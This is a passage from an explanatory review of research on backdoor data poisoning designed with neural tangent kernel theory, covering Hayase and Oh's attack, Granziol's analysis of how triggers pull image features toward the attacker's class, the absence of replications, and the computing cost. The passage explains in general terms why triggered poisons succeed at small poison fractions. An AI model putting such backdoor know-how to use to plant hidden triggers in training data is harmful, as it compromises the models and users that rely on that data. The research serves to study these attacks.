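Two other network results partly agree with the kernel theory. Attacks became effective at poison fractions too small for the trigger to appear clearly in the curvature of the loss, as the theory predicts when a poison is very similar to the triggered input. The theory's assumption about similarity also held approximately in the network's last hidden layer. With 1% poison, adding the trigger moved the average image from each of the other nine classes much closer to the centre of the attacker's class. For one class, the distance fell from 5.9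 to 1.6.

These features came from a network that had trained on the poison, so the attack helped produce the features it needed to succeed. A kernel calculated before the attack might not have placed the triggered images near the attacker's class. Granziol's experiments therefore support the general direction of the kernel predictions, but they do not show that a kernel fixed in advance could predict the ASR. He gets a much closer match from a linear model of handwritten digits, which has no features that can change. In that model, the formula for adding the trigger reproduces the retrained weights almost perfectly.

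### No replications or comparisons across widths

No independent replication of Hayase and Oh's results on networks seems to have appeared by October 2026. Hayase returns to the kernel attack in a doctoral thesis supervised by Oh, *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (2026), and pairs it with a defence that looks for traces of poison in a network's hidden representations, but this is not an independent test. The work also seems little known among others who study poisoning with the NTK. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe the test-time attack by Tsilivis and Kempe as the only existing attack besides NTGA that uses the NTK.

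There also seems to be no published study that designs kernel poisons for networks of several widths and measures how many attacks transfer at each width. If the infinite-width theory applies, poisons designed on the NTK at initialisation should become more effective as the network becomes lazier. Hayase and Oh's ablation compares three kernels for a network of one width, so it can't show how quickly this happens, or whether it happens at widths that developers use. Such a study would also have to measure how much the kernel changes during training, because width alone does not determine whether a network is lazy.

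The computing time required may be one reason for the lack of further tests. Hayase and Oh needed between 5 and 12 hours on four A100 GPUs to design each set of poisons, after spending two GPU-hours calculating the kernel for the clean data. The computation needed for the kernel model's predictions grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so going from 8,000 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10 would multiply that part of the work by about 244. A comparison across widths would have to repeat it for every network.
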